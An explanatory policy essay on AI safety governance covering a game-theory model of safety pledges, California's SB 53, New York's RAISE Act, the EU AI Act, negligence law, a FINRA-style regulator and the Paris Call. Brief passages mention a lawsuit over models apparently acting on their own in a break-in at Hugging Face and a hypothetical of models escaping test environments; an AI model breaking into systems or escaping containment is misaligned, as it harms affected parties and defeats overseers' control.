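*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) uses a mathematical model to study when safety pledges work. In the model, teams race to build a valuable AI system, and each can be careful or careless. Careless teams work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. The model is evolutionary, meaning that teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

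Suppose a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one and has a 40% chance of disaster. The table shows a team's average return for each month of the race, where 1 is what a careful team would earn if it won the whole prize.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless team | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Two careful teams share the prize and get 0.5 each. A careless team beats a careful one to the prize and gets 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Two careless teams share that 0.9 and get 0.45 each. Two careful teams therefore do better than two careless ones, but each team does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, so carelessness spreads.

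A promise to be careful doesn't change any of these numbers, so a team that has made one still gains by breaking it. But suppose a team that breaks its promise has to slow down to 0.8 times a careful team's speed, perhaps because it loses access to some of its chips. It then loses the race to a careful rival and earns nothing, when it would have earned 0.5 by keeping the promise. Han and colleagues found that promises backed by sanctions like this led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered, whether other teams or an institution imposed the sanctions.

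They prefer this to punishing every team that takes risks. If the chance of disaster were only 20%, two careless teams would earn 0.6 each, so a rule that slowed everyone down would waste some of the benefits. However, these figures include only the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster also killed members of the public, even a 20% chance could be far too high.

The accord includes the pledge but no penalty for breaking it. The other signatories may also never learn that a company broke its promise, because the auditors report to the company's own board. In the example, a team that never made the promise would also escape the penalty, and a careful team would still lose to that team.

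### Laws that make safety frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act have penalties. Developers of general-purpose models must comply with the AI Act, and the EU's voluntary code of practice explains one way to do so.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the main duties apply only if their group's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue limit | Developers that offer a model with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
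| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models, report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
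| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a developer under these rules by early December 2026, though at least one developer has been accused of breaking them. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

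As the dispute shows, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards and then to do what it has written, but doesn't set how strict they must be. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

This makes companies' promises legally binding, which the Seoul commitments did not, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. When xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty in 2025, it faced no legal consequences. Under SB 53, a similar breach could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. xAI's June 2026 framework has no numerical limits, so a violation would be much harder to prove. The law may not have been the reason for the change, but other companies will have noticed that vague promises are legally safer. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance document, which may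 partly serve to protect its more ambitious commitments from this pressure to promise less.

New York's law will work in much the same way, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The legislature first passed a stronger version, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that rule.

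European law is stricter, because the AI Act's duties apply whatever a company has written in its framework. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must give the European Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model. They must also let independent outside evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Much of this information stays confidential, so the public may learn less from European law than from California's.

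The fines are also much larger. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, which is the closest AI equivalent to the American nuclear regulator's power to shut down Peach Bottom. The Commission has not yet restricted or recalled a model, so developers can't be sure how willing it is to do so.

### Which developers the laws reach

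These laws do apply to some companies that did little voluntarily. xAI wrote its last two frameworks with SB 53 and the EU code in mind. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the AI Act. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised at Seoul, signed the code and would have to give the AI Office a framework for any model above the threshold.

| Developer | State laws in the US | EU AI Act |
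|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Covered | Covered |
| Meta | Covered | Covered, though it did not sign the code |
| Mistral | Probably too small so far | Covered if a model passes the threshold |
| DeepSeek | Probably not covered | Covered only if a model passes the threshold or the Commission designates it |
| A start-up with a very large model but few sales | Only lighter duties in California | Covered once it offers the model in the EU |

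Developers that get strong results with little computing power, including by distilling other companies' models, will tend to fall below the computing thresholds. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek built R1, the model that made it famous, on V3. Its newer models have probably used more computing power.

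The laws also have limited power over open-weight models. The AI Act does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk, so the Commission could fine their developer, but it can't recall downloaded copies. A foreign developer with no offices or customers in California or Europe has little reason to fear a fine from either.

The American laws may not last either. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Duball notes that Congress has tried to override them. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress must act itself rather than leave AI to the states, because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. A federal law could cover developers that the states miss, but if it only overrode the state laws, American developers would be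 left with little more than the accord.

### Reasonable care in court

A voluntary practice can become a legal duty even if no legislature acts. When someone injured by a company sues it for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. American courts accept an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A company that did less than its industry usually does would need to justify the difference, while one that followed the usual practice has a partial defence.

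The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which an American appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so their captains missed the forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Only one tug company made a practice of installing radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

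This could help careful AI developers' practices spread to others. If the six signatories all use outside auditors by early 2027, a seventh developer that refuses to hire one could struggle to explain that decision to a jury. Under Hand's reasoning, a court could even hold a developer to a good practice that only one competitor has adopted. A company might copy the practice before anyone sues, either to avoid this risk or because its insurer wants to avoid it.

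Hand later suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. For example, if an audit costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, it prevents $10 million of expected harm, so skipping it looks careless. With AI, that one percentage point is hard to estimate, since nobody knows how often such accidents will happen or how many an audit would prevent.

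Common practice can also protect companies that do too little. If all six signatories hire undemanding auditors, each can point out that it did what the others did. A court can reject that defence under *The T.J. Hooper*, but the plaintiff would have to persuade it that the whole industry was careless.

The plaintiff must also show that the missing precaution caused the harm. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the developer could argue that an audit would not have found the weakness, that the criminal was responsible, or that another model would have worked just as well. The last argument gets stronger as more open-weight models become available. A developer with few assets also can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, just as West Fertilizer couldn't.

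Finally, fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from making promises in the first place, as it did at first among Canadian chemical companies.

The law on AI accidents is unsettled. Duball reports that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, brought under a California law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't escape liability by saying its models acted on their own. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so private plaintiffs must base their claims on other laws.

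### An industry regulator with government backing

One 2026 proposal would create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and can overturn the penalties.

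FINRA's main advantage over Responsible Care is that federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join it, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. In the Han model, FINRA would be an institution that can slow down a firm that breaks its promise, and firms could not avoid this by refusing to promise anything.

AI companies couldn't create such a body by themselves, because Congress would have to put an agency in charge of it and make membership compulsory. Otherwise, a developer that disliked the rules could ignore them, and the other members might break competition law if they punished it. The courts could also limit the body's independence. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably could not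 have that much power on its own.

Critics often say these plans would let large firms write the rules for their rivals. This has already happened to some extent, since the head of one signatory reportedly drafted the accord. Cofone (2026) argues more generally in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI companies, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems.

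Large firms could abuse this power by demanding audits that a company like OpenAI can easily afford and a start-up can't, or by writing rules so weak that they never have to change anything themselves. Weak rules are the more immediate worry, because the accord doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it and so can't yet hurt smaller rivals. Expensive audits would become a problem if Congress turned the accord into law without exempting small companies. But an exemption could let a small, careless developer with a dangerous model escape the rules, as California's $500 million limit may already do.

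FINRA deals with part of this problem through its board. Members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it, and small firms have their own seats. An AI body could do the same, though it would need outside members who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for work.

### The case for starting with promises

Supporters see the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg said "this is a start", and the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord leaves room for innovation, including in safety.

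This argument has some merit. Nobody has much experience of auditing frontier models, and a law that specified the wrong tests would be hard to change. If the six companies try different kinds of audit and share the results, lawmakers will have better evidence. Safety frameworks developed this way, from METR's proposal in 2023 to California's law in 2025.

Critics doubt that the next step will come. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published the same month as the accord, warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, and thinks the race between developers also has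 to change.

The politics favour the critics' prediction for now. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI's growth and rejected calls for guardrails, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid progress had made an earlier congressional report's proposals obsolete. A president who rules out regulation also weakens the threat that helps make companies follow voluntary programmes. State and European laws replace some of that pressure, especially on companies that sell in Europe.

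### The Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered support for a separate set of promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

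| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Google and Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |

The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers, did not sign the Paris Call either. The words "where appropriate" also let each company decide when outsiders should test its models.

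The shared alerts may be more useful. If one company discovers that its models can escape a common type of test environment, a warning could help every other developer fix the problem, and most would want to know even if they cared little about their rivals' approval. Acting on a warning takes little effort, but sending one is harder because the company has to admit to its competitors and several governments that something went wrong.
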